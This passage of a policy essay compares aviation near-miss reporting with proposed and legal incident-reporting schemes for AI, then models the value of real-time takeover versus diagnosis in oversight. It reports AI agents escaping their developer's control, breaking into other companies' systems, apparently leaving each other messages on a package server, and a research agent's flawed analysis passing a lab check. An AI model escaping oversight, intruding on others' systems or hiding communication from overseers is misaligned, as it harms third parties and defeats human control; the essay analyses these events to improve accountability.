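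We can't tell from the reports whether flying has become safer, because people choose whether to file them. If people report 10 per cent of 1,000 dangerous events one year and 20 per cent of 800 the next, the number of reports rises from 100 to 160 even though there were fewer dangerous events.

The total number of reports is a poor measure of danger. Reports fell by 39 per cent in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, and by 2023 they were almost back to the 2019 level. The FAA warns in its guide to the database that people generally shouldn't use the reports to work out trends. It adds that nobody checks their accuracy, except through the alert programme, and that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. It recommends using the reports to find hazards that deserve a closer look.

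The case for collecting near misses also assumes that they have the same causes as accidents. Johnson cites early evidence for this from the Dutch chemical industry, but also a study by Wright that raises doubts. Wright analysed 165 confidential reports from Scottish railway staff. Technical faults made up 21 per cent of the causes of near misses but only 1 per cent of the causes of unsafe acts, such as a driver testing the brakes in the wrong way. Problems with management and organisation made up 30 per cent of the causes of near misses and 54 per cent of the causes of unsafe acts. Wright didn't compare either group with accidents, so the study can't show that near misses predict accidents badly. But it does suggest that a company collecting only one kind of minor event will get a skewed picture of its problems.

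ASRS would pay for itself if it prevented about one death every two years. The contract costs about $3 million a year, NASA estimates that the reporters' time is worth roughly the same amount, and the US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million. This calculation leaves out what airports and airlines spend on acting on ASRS alerts. It is easy to believe that ASRS prevents that many deaths, but this is a judgement, not a measurement.

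NASA could at least measure how often an alert leads to a change. Its briefing gives the number of alerts and some examples of success, but not the share of recipients who fixed anything.

### When the same hazard keeps coming back

Johnson mainly objects that many reports "do little more than remind their operators of hazards" that everyone already understands. Reports of trivial events can overwhelm managers, and the money spent on reporting might do more good if it went to fixing problems.

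In one of Johnson's examples, from the British equivalent of ASRS, a pilot entered a longitude as west instead of east before take-off. The crew learned of the error in flight when a flight attendant mentioned that the passengers' map showed the plane in the Canaries instead of the western Mediterranean. The reporting system's editors advised having a second pilot check each entry. Crews had heard similar advice in training for almost twenty years but still made entry errors.

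But Johnson also argues that repeated reports are informative. If trained crews make the same data-entry mistake for years, the likely cause is a badly designed computer, and another reminder to be careful won't fix it. A repeated report means that earlier reports haven't led to an effective fix, and it can be evidence that the equipment should be changed.

*CALLBACK*'s August 2026 issue illustrates both points. It printed five reports about crowded airspace, and three described problems that the reporters said were common or had lasted for years. In one, an air traffic controller described a jet approaching Teterboro Airport in New Jersey on a collision course with a small aircraft that was not in contact with the controller. The approach offers jets no protection from such traffic. The controller wrote that controllers had been "screaming about this for years" and was "absolutely begging"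 for someone to review the approach.

The editors picked these five reports, so they don't show how common known hazards are in the database. But the Teterboro controller had already diagnosed the problem and suggested two remedies. An analyst can keep sending such reports to the FAA, but jets will still encounter small aircraft there until someone redraws the airspace or changes the rules. Reports of known hazards are worth collecting if someone counts them and is held accountable for the hazards that recur.

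### SAFE, a draft scheme for AI agents

On 4 August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as an example of what SAFE is meant to achieve.

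Under the draft, members would report certain near misses and any incident in which an AI system breaks into someone else's system, exposes confidential information or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a member would tell the affected organisation as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days, where appropriate, and publish an update on repairs within 90. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.

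A company would have to report an incident even if its model had thought it was in a simulation, as Claude did in Anthropic's tests. Members would also have to keep the agent's prompts, tool calls, permissions and other records that investigators need.

OpenAI's responders discovered on 5 July that agents had taken over one of its servers. If the final rules counted that as a near miss, the timetable would have required OpenAI to report it to SAFE by 10 July, the day before the agents first ran commands at Hugging Face. SAFE could hardly have warned Hugging Face in a day, but someone at OpenAI would have had to explain in the report why the agents had attacked the server, and might have realised that nobody knew.

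SAFE resembles ASRS less than its supporters suggest. ASRS relies on what people write on a form and refers accidents to other agencies. The NTSB investigates accidents and reads the flight recorders. The Linux Foundation, however, describes ASRS as designed to analyse and respond to flight accidents, and an Nvidia vice president told Axios that ASRS investigators can use flight recorder data. SAFE would combine the jobs of ASRS and the NTSB, collecting confidential reports of near misses and detailed evidence about serious incidents.

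That makes confidentiality much harder. NASA protects reporters partly by destroying the original reports, so lawyers can't demand them. SAFE's members, however, would have to preserve the evidence. *Flight recorders without immunity*, a newsletter from the technology company TinyFish, points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could ask a court for the same logs. The draft gives members no legal protection against this.

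In an AI scheme, it would also be hard to hide who was reporting. Airline and air-taxi pilots filed nearly 5,800 reports in June 2026 alone, so a report without a name reveals little about who filed it. But only a few companies train the most capable models, so a report that an unreleased model had escaped through a package server could point to one of them even with every name removed.

Accascina objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. Pilots trust ASRS because NASA, a public body with no commercial interest, runs it, while SAFE's own members would run SAFE and governments could only observe. The Linux Foundation promises that no single company or part of the industry would control the findings. Accascina would still give public institutions a role in defining incidents and distributing lessons, and proposes that reports be confidential and lessons public by default.

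SAFE also lacks some of the companies it most needs, since OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance when it published the draft. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as a request for comments. A good design may not be enough without industry support. According to Johnson, a European network for exchanging confidential aviation reports ran from 1992 to 1999 and closed because parts of the industry didn't support it.

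### What the laws require

Reporting to SAFE would be voluntary in that no company would have to join. California, New York and the European Union have made some reports compulsory.

| Scheme | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Protection for the reporter | Who learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Anyone involved in aviation | NASA | Any time, but within 10 days to avoid a penalty | Name removed; limited waiver of FAA penalties | Everyone, through the database and newsletter |
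| SAFE (draft) | Member organisations | The exchange | 4 business days | Confidential first report; no immunity | Members, and the public in some cases |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Exempt from public-records requests; no immunity | The state, and the public through anonymised yearly summaries |
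| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No immunity | Mainly the state |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Confidentiality rules; no immunity | Mainly regulators |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly. A developer must report if the theft or loss of control of a model leads to death or injury. It must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term the law ties to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more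 likely.

SB 53 doesn't limit these incidents to models that the public can use. It also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face copied code and didn't hurt anyone, and California officials said that the incident fell below the threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

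New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53. Lawmakers amended the act to follow SB 53 closely, so there are probably still incidents that developers don't have to report, and the shorter deadline won't help with those.

In the EU, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days, but that requirement will have little practical effect until the postponed high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. A separate duty, shown in the table, already applies to the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

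It is less clear whether the EU duty covers models used only inside a company. According to the Act's preamble, a model isn't on the market if its developer uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A research model in a hacking test might fit that description until it breaks into another company. OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident. GovAI doesn't say whether OpenAI had to, but points out that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

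Near misses remain the largest gap. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts them as incidents and notes that experts had not agreed on a definition of an AI incident by July 2025. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The sighting at OpenAI in May 2026 and the alert in June were events of this kind, but OpenAI would probably not have had to report either one under the American laws.

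A wider duty would also produce far more reports. If companies had to report every odd thing an agent did, a state office could soon face the problem Johnson describes, where a few important cases are lost among thousands of trivial ones. NASA copes because its analysts know aviation and because it needs to write an alert for only one report in several hundred. California's emergency office would need people who can read an agent's logs.

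### Immunity and accountability

People who think companies should share their failures disagree about what to offer in return. Confidentiality and immunity encourage reporting, but they may also protect a company that should be held responsible for the harm it did.

A company that is free to stay silent can compare the cost of reporting with the expected cost of silence. Reporting brings lawsuits and bad publicity that cost *R*. Staying silent costs a larger amount *S* if someone finds out, which happens with probability *q*. Reporting is therefore cheaper only if *R* < *qS*. If reporting would cost $20 million and getting caught would cost $100 million, the company saves money by reporting only if the chance of discovery is above 20 per cent.

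Discovery can be unlikely. Two organisations had not noticed that Anthropic's models had broken into their systems until Anthropic told them. A fine for failing to report raises *S*, but even $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows for one violation, would lower the threshold in this example only from 20 per cent to 19.8 per cent. Immunity could instead lower *R* a great deal.

Supporters of confidentiality can also argue that it takes no information away from the public. US aviation officials made this argument when they defended a law that kept voluntary safety reports out of the public's reach, saying that without the law the government would never have received the information. Johnson quotes the same officials as saying that the biggest remaining obstacle to sharing in the United States was probably the fear that someone would use the information in a lawsuit. They doubted that Congress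 would ever forbid that.

Events since July have given companies reason to worry about publishing their failures. After OpenAI published a detailed account of its own, California opened an investigation and subpoenaed the company (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). Lawyers at other AI companies may advise publishing less.

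OpenAI doesn't seem to have drawn that conclusion. In September, the month California opened its investigation, OpenAI announced its own framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). But OpenAI was already under intense scrutiny, and a company with an undiscovered incident might behave differently. NASA, which runs ASRS, predicts that removing the system's protections would cause "a significant loss of safety data". The prediction is reasonable, but nobody has tested it by removing the protections.

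The argument for accountability is that AI companies are less exposed to the harm from their accidents than pilots are. Pilots sit in the aircraft, so they have a strong reason to prevent accidents even if the FAA never punishes them. When an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computers, most of the harm falls on the stranger. The threat of having to pay for that harm is one of the main reasons for a company to spend money on prevention, and immunity would weaken that threat.

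Outsiders can also see much less of what goes wrong in AI than in aviation. Justin Flores, a reader who replied to Accascina's article, noted that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft on radar whether or not its pilot files a report. With AI, Flores wrote, the public knew nothing until the companies chose to speak. A government that gave AI companies immunity for volunteering evidence would reward them for releasing information it had few other ways to get. Flores thought it would be hard to persuade lawmakers to grant such immunity.

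This is a strong argument against broad immunity, but ASRS excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations. An AI scheme that copied ASRS faithfully could have protected the team at OpenAI that saw agents on the internet in May, when as far as anyone knew no outsider had suffered harm. It would not have protected OpenAI from Hugging Face or the state of California after the break-in. Cruise couldn't have used it to hide that its car had dragged a woman along a street either.

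GovAI also takes a middle course. It recommends piloting safe harbours, which are limited legal protections for companies that report early and candidly, along with independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The two policies are compatible if the protection applies to what a company reports but not to its liability for harm. A company would then have a reason to report a problem while it is small, and would still have to pay for damage if it waited too long.

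Deciding which incidents qualify for a waiver would be harder than in aviation. Regulators can usually tell whether an aircraft has had an accident, but people could argue for months about whether agents that took over their developer's own server had done harm. The requirement that a violation be inadvertent would also be hard to apply. OpenAI didn't intend its agents to attack anyone, but it deliberately turned off safeguards for the test. And a waiver that a pilot can use once in five years would be of little use to a company that runs thousands of agents and might have several incidents in a week.

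Protecting employees instead of companies would remove some of these difficulties. Most ASRS reports come from individuals who describe their own mistakes or the hazards they see at work, and the airline's liability is a separate matter. AI labs also have employees who see hazards at work. Two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring months before the break-in, and Robbie Miller warned managers at Uber days before the Tempe crash. All three sent their warnings up the chain of command, to people who had reasons to keep the tests running.

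SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, and the EU's AI Office accepts anonymous tips. Both send reports to the authorities, which was also the problem with the FAA's scheme in 1975. They suit accusations better than an engineer's note that agents seem to be leaving each other messages on a package server. NASA gives pilots a neutral outsider who reads their reports within a week, removes their names and warns people who could face the same problem. None of the AI schemes in the table offers staff this service. Even if one did, the engineer's identity would be difficult to keep secret if only a handful of people had seen the server.

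## Comparing the value of takeover and diagnosis

An organisation with a limited number of skilled people must decide how many should stand ready to intervene and how many should investigate failures and get them fixed. The best split depends mostly on how often the same failure would come back. A simple model shows why, though all its numbers are invented.

### A fault that would strike twelve times

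Suppose a fault would cause *n* harmful events in a year if nobody did anything about it. Overseers who are ready to take over prevent the harm in 30 per cent of these events, or 0.3*n*.

Investigators can't undo the event they are investigating, but each event has a 15 per cent chance of leading to a permanent fix before the next one is due. (For instance, staff might record half of the events, explain 60 per cent of those, and fix half of the ones they explain in time.) The first event always happens. The second has an 85 per cent chance of happening, the third 0.85², and so on. The expected number of events that still happen is

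1 + 0.85 + 0.85² + … + 0.85ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − 0.85ⁿ)/0.15

Diagnosis averts the rest, which is *n* − (1 − 0.85ⁿ)/0.15.

| Events due | Averted by takeover alone | Averted by diagnosis alone | Averted by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| 30 | 9.0 | 23.4 | 25.4 |

Diagnosis averts nothing when a fault occurs only once. It averts as many events as takeover when there are six, and when there are 12 it averts 6.3 to takeover's 3.6. Using both averts 8.0 of the 12, less than the sum of the two, because a fix prevents some events that takeover would otherwise have averted.

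The number of events diagnosis needs to match takeover depends on both rates. It would be about 15 if takeover averted 59 per cent of events, as Waymo estimated for its 2019 operators. It would be 16 if takeover still averted 30 per cent but each event had only a 5 per cent chance of leading to a fix.

If staff recorded every event instead of half of them, the chance of a fix would double to 30 per cent, and diagnosis would avert 8.7 of 12 events. Software can often do the recording, so better records may be the cheapest improvement available.

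### Slow fixes, partial fixes and failures that never repeat

The model overstates the value of diagnosis because it assumes that every fix arrives immediately and works completely. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot stopped working, the pilots lost control, and all 228 people on board died. Elish (2019) reports in *Moral Crumple Zones* that Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, but that this aircraft still had the old ones. The people on board therefore still depended on the pilots to keep control.

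If every fix in the model takes effect four events late, diagnosis averts only 3.1 of 12 events, fewer than takeover.

Fixes also usually make a failure rarer without eliminating it, according to ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth Analysis*, a manual for engineers, which gives a typical average reduction of about 70 per cent. At that rate, diagnosis would match the value of takeover at nine events instead of six. A fix can also add a new fault. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, by Yin, Yuan and colleagues, examines incorrect fixes in Linux and three other operating systems.

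| Change to the example | Events due | Takeover alone | Diagnosis alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 12 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| Fixes take effect four events late | 12 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| A fix prevents 70% of later events | 12 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Every event has a different cause | 12 | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Thousands of copies share the fault | 50 | 15 | 43.3 | 45.3 |
| Those copies all fail at once | 50 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

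Diagnosis prevents none of the 12 events if their causes are all unrelated. But a deeper investigation can reveal that seemingly unrelated failures share a cause. OpenAI's agents escaped through different flaws before and after the July 2026 repair, but they had similar reasons for looking for a way out. An investigator who finds such a shared cause can prevent failures that would otherwise look isolated.

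Diagnosis is much more valuable when many machines run the same software. Suppose 5,000 machines share a fault, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing because of it in a year. The owner of one machine will probably never see the failure and gains little from investigating it. Across all the machines, the fault would cause about 50 failures in a year, and diagnosis would avert about 43 of them. Diagnosis can do this only if owners tell the developer what happened and the developer can update every machine. There must also be time between failures, because if a bad update makes 50 machines fail on the same afternoon, only takeover or a central halt can help.

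Real systems have many faults, some much rarer than others. Engineers reduce them through a process called "test, analyze, and fix". According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, each tenfold increase in testing time commonly cuts the average failure rate by about the same proportion. One likely reason is that common faults show up early and engineers fix them first. The faults that remain in a mature system are mostly rare, so a larger share of its failures will be ones nobody has seen before. Diagnosis can't prevent those failures, and overseers have had no practice with them.

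### Harm that nobody can undo

If a single failure would kill everyone on board, *n* is effectively 1. Diagnosis would come too late, and takeover would still fail 70 per cent of the time at the model's rate. The safest course is to make the event impossible, for example by isolating the system, limiting what it can do or not running it. If people run it, they should be ready to stop it before they know exactly what is wrong.

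The fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in April 2019 shows the danger of waiting for a diagnosis. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes how the alarm sent a message to an office in the cathedral without giving the exact location. French fire alarms don't call the fire brigade automatically, to avoid false callouts. An employee on his third day had to send a guard to check, and the guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then rang his manager, who didn't answer at first. More than 30 minutes passed between the first alarm and the call to the fire brigade.

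The employee should have been able to call the fire brigade before looking for the fire, because a false callout would have wasted some of the firefighters' time, whereas the fire destroyed much of a medieval roof.

Diagnosis can still help prevent a catastrophe if milder events come first. Suppose that each of the 12 events in the model has a 2 per cent chance of being catastrophic. Without takeover or diagnosis, the chance of at least one catastrophe during the year is about 22 per cent. Takeover alone lowers this to 16 per cent, diagnosis alone to 11 per cent, and both together to 8 per cent. Diagnosis lowers the risk more than takeover here, even though the harm is irreversible, because most catastrophes would come after several minor events that people could have investigated.

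That result depends on the minor events having the same cause as the catastrophe, and on people investigating events that did little damage, which they often fail to do. An 8 per cent chance of catastrophe may still be far too high to justify running the system.

### How each function helps or hinders the other

A takeover helps engineers decide what to investigate, because it marks a moment when somebody thought the system was going wrong. But they can't observe what would have happened without it. They may be able to find out by simulation, as Waymo did, but a busy organisation may count the averted event as a success and not investigate further.

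The chance that a successful takeover leads to a fix can matter as much as the quality of the takeovers. Suppose that chance is only 5 per cent, because nobody looks into these events. Takeover and diagnosis together then avert 7.4 of 12 events instead of 8.0. If takeovers attract attention and the chance rises to 30 per cent, the total is 8.7.

Overseers who misunderstand a failure can make it worse. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Emergency pumps started automatically. The control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water in one important tank, and other readings misled the operators into thinking too much water was flowing, so they shut the pumps off. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its core melted. A journalist later said that the plant would have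 saved itself if the operators hadn't intervened. Elish thinks this puts too much of the blame on people who had the wrong information, but their takeover still did harm. A fair estimate of the value of takeover has to subtract the harm done in cases like this one.

Early diagnosis can make takeovers more successful before a fix arrives. In the example where fixes arrive four events late, investigators could warn the overseers as soon as they understand the fault. If the warning doubles the success rate of takeovers to 60 per cent until the fix takes effect, takeover and diagnosis together avert 6.7 of 12 events instead of 5.8. A warning about the sensors, along with practice in recovering from a stall, might have helped the pilots of Flight 447. They needed to lower the nose to regain speed, but one of them kept pulling it up.

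Giving both jobs to one person makes them less likely to succeed at an emergency takeover. Suppose taking notes for diagnosis cuts an overseer's success rate from 30 to 20 per cent. Over 12 events, takeover and diagnosis together still avert 7.4 events, compared with 3.6 for an undistracted overseer whose failures nobody investigates. Over three events, the gain and the loss roughly cancel out. If a single event could do irreversible harm, taking notes only makes things worse.

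The driver of a test car should only drive or watch the road, and leave recording what happens to software or a colleague. Uber divided the work this way after the Tempe crash. Someone who reads alerts about a slow process can more easily both intervene and keep records, as long as stopping the harm comes first.

### Whether real-time oversight matters most

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in 2025. The paper concerns systems that help decide matters such as who gets a loan or a welfare payment. It describes real-time oversight as the kind that "can be most consequential", because a person can still step in before a decision takes effect.

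Someone about to lose a benefit by mistake needs the error corrected before the payment stops, because improving the algorithm next year won't help them pay this month's rent. The EDPS similarly points out that when staff review only a sample of decisions afterwards, the harm may already have happened, and people whose cases fall outside the sample may never get a correction.

But the argument is about what an overseer could do, and in many of the EDPS's own examples the overseers did little. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations 95 per cent of the time, though some of that agreement may have been deserved. In Poland, advisers at job centres could formally override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories, but some managers discouraged or forbade it. In an experiment on hiring and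 lending, 1,400 professionals were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that wasn't.

If overseers catch few errors, real-time oversight may avert much less than the 30 per cent in the model. The same algorithm may also make thousands of decisions, so a fault in it will usually repeat. Both points favour diagnosis. The EDPS accepts much of this and recommends outside audits, feedback from the people affected, and an analysis of root causes when oversight fails. It also quotes the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, who argues that governments need safeguards before they start using algorithms, because the damage may be irreversible. A person checking decisions one at a time can't provide that kind of prevention.

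*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) is much more critical. Green examined 41 policies and found two flaws. The first is that people generally can't do what the policies require. Police in London, for example, judged facial-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override risk scores, typically to detain defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explaining an algorithm's advice can make people trust the advice more even when it is wrong.

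The second flaw is that a human overseer makes a bad system look acceptable. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld a sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score that can't change any sentence is useless. If it can change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

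Green's evidence for the first flaw doesn't carry over well to emergencies because it mostly concerns predictions about people, where an official has no obvious sign that a particular prediction is wrong. A driver can see a car approaching in the wrong lane, and Waymo's estimates suggest that trained operators often respond well. Green also cites an exception among government algorithms, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

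The second flaw does apply to diagnosis. Uber's one-second delay in emergency braking would have been much harder to defend with nobody in the driver's seat. Diagnosis can provide similar cover, since a company can cite its incident reports as proof that it acts responsibly while it keeps selling an unsafe product.

Green would keep people overseeing algorithms, but would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all and show by experiment that people can oversee it. Researchers would usually test members of the public first, then the officials who will do the job. The public or an elected body would review the results before the agency could use the system, and the agency would keep tracking overrides afterwards. Companies could test emergency overseers in a similar way, by staging failures and counting how many the overseers catch.

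### Who takes the blame

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a person who takes the blame in this way protects the reputation of the technology.

Flight 447 is one of Elish's main examples. News reports concentrated on the pilots, who made serious mistakes, but the aircraft also misled them. When its nose was far too high, the computer rejected the sensor reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the right response, the reading became valid and the warning started again. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

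Misplaced blame makes the next failure more likely. A company that dismisses an operator and closes the case may leave a confusing alarm unfixed, and other operators may learn to keep quiet about their mistakes. In the model, both effects would lower the 15 per cent chance of a fix.

Elish offers a counterexample in the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Its display indicated that no dose had been delivered, so a technician would give another. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians escaped most of the blame. But the diagnosis was slow, and the machine injured more patients in the meantime.

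These cases illustrate the idea well, but because Elish chose them for that purpose, they can't show how often operators are unfairly blamed. The Tempe crash only partly fits the idea. Within days, the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, long before investigators described the software's failures. But the operator had real control over the car, and the NTSB faulted both her and Uber, which seems fairer than blaming either alone.

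Elish's argument is strongest when people are given a takeover job they can't do, and weaker when overseers have a clear view, a working control and enough time.

### Knowing when to press pause

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that companies give users of AI agents pause buttons and approval prompts but not enough knowledge to use them. They observed a biology laboratory that was testing whether agents could do routine scientific work.

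One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the result passed the laboratory's check. The scientists found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. Being able to pause the agent would not have helped, because nobody had seen a reason to do so.

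Following an agent's work as it happens can be impractical. In another test that Passi and Singh describe, five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one geography question. The messages came to 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading.

Diagnosis done in advance can give an overseer something simpler to watch. The laboratory's lead researcher plotted the movements of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate as it walks. If the lines on the plot don't alternate, something has gone wrong, and the researcher can stop the analysis without reading the agent's code. But the plot can look normal despite some errors. For example, some programming languages number items from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame.

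Passi and Singh also think that reviewing an agent's work afterwards is not always enough, because small mistakes can compound during a run and become expensive or irreversible. They want users to set limits on the agent before it starts and to have useful signals while it runs.

Their detailed evidence comes from one laboratory, whose scientists reviewed the agents' work after each run instead of watching it live. The mistakes were also subtle. Summer Yue knew at once that her agent should stop, and lacked only a control that worked from her phone. How much an overseer needs to know before pressing pause depends on how visible the failure is and how much harm a needless pause would do.

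### An investigator with no power to stop the system

A sceptic might say that an investigator who can't stop anything only documents harm, and the case of England's 2020 exam grades supports this. When exams were cancelled in the pandemic, the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

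If managers in the model act on only one in ten of the findings that would otherwise have led to a fix, the chance of a fix falls from 15 to 1.5 per cent, and diagnosis averts 0.9 of 12 events instead of 6.3. Diagnosis therefore has little value when managers ignore most findings, at least until someone else reads them.

But investigators don't need the power to stop a system if someone with power over it will listen. The Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint its X even though NASA had no power over it. The control that Manheim and Homewood consider essential to preventive oversight can belong to someone other than the person who finds the problem.

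Stop authority matters most when a fix will take time and the system would otherwise keep running. In the example where fixes arrive four events late, the delay allows 3.1 more events. An organisation could avert all of these by keeping the system off from when it understood the fault until the fix was ready, but it would lose the system's useful work in the meantime. Keeping the system off after the first event would avert 11 of the 12 events but would lose much more of that work.

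In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed after an automated system repeatedly pushed its nose down. Airlines kept flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on a software change, and in March 2019 a second one crashed in much the same way. Regulators then grounded the fleet. Grounding it after the first crash would have prevented the second, even without a finished fix.

Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its access, inspect its records, demand a rerun or escalate a concern. One person doesn't need all of these powers. An investigator who also decided when to stop the system would have to judge their own decision, so there is a reason to separate some of them. An organisation could let investigators block a restart until they are satisfied, and give someone else the power to order the first stop.
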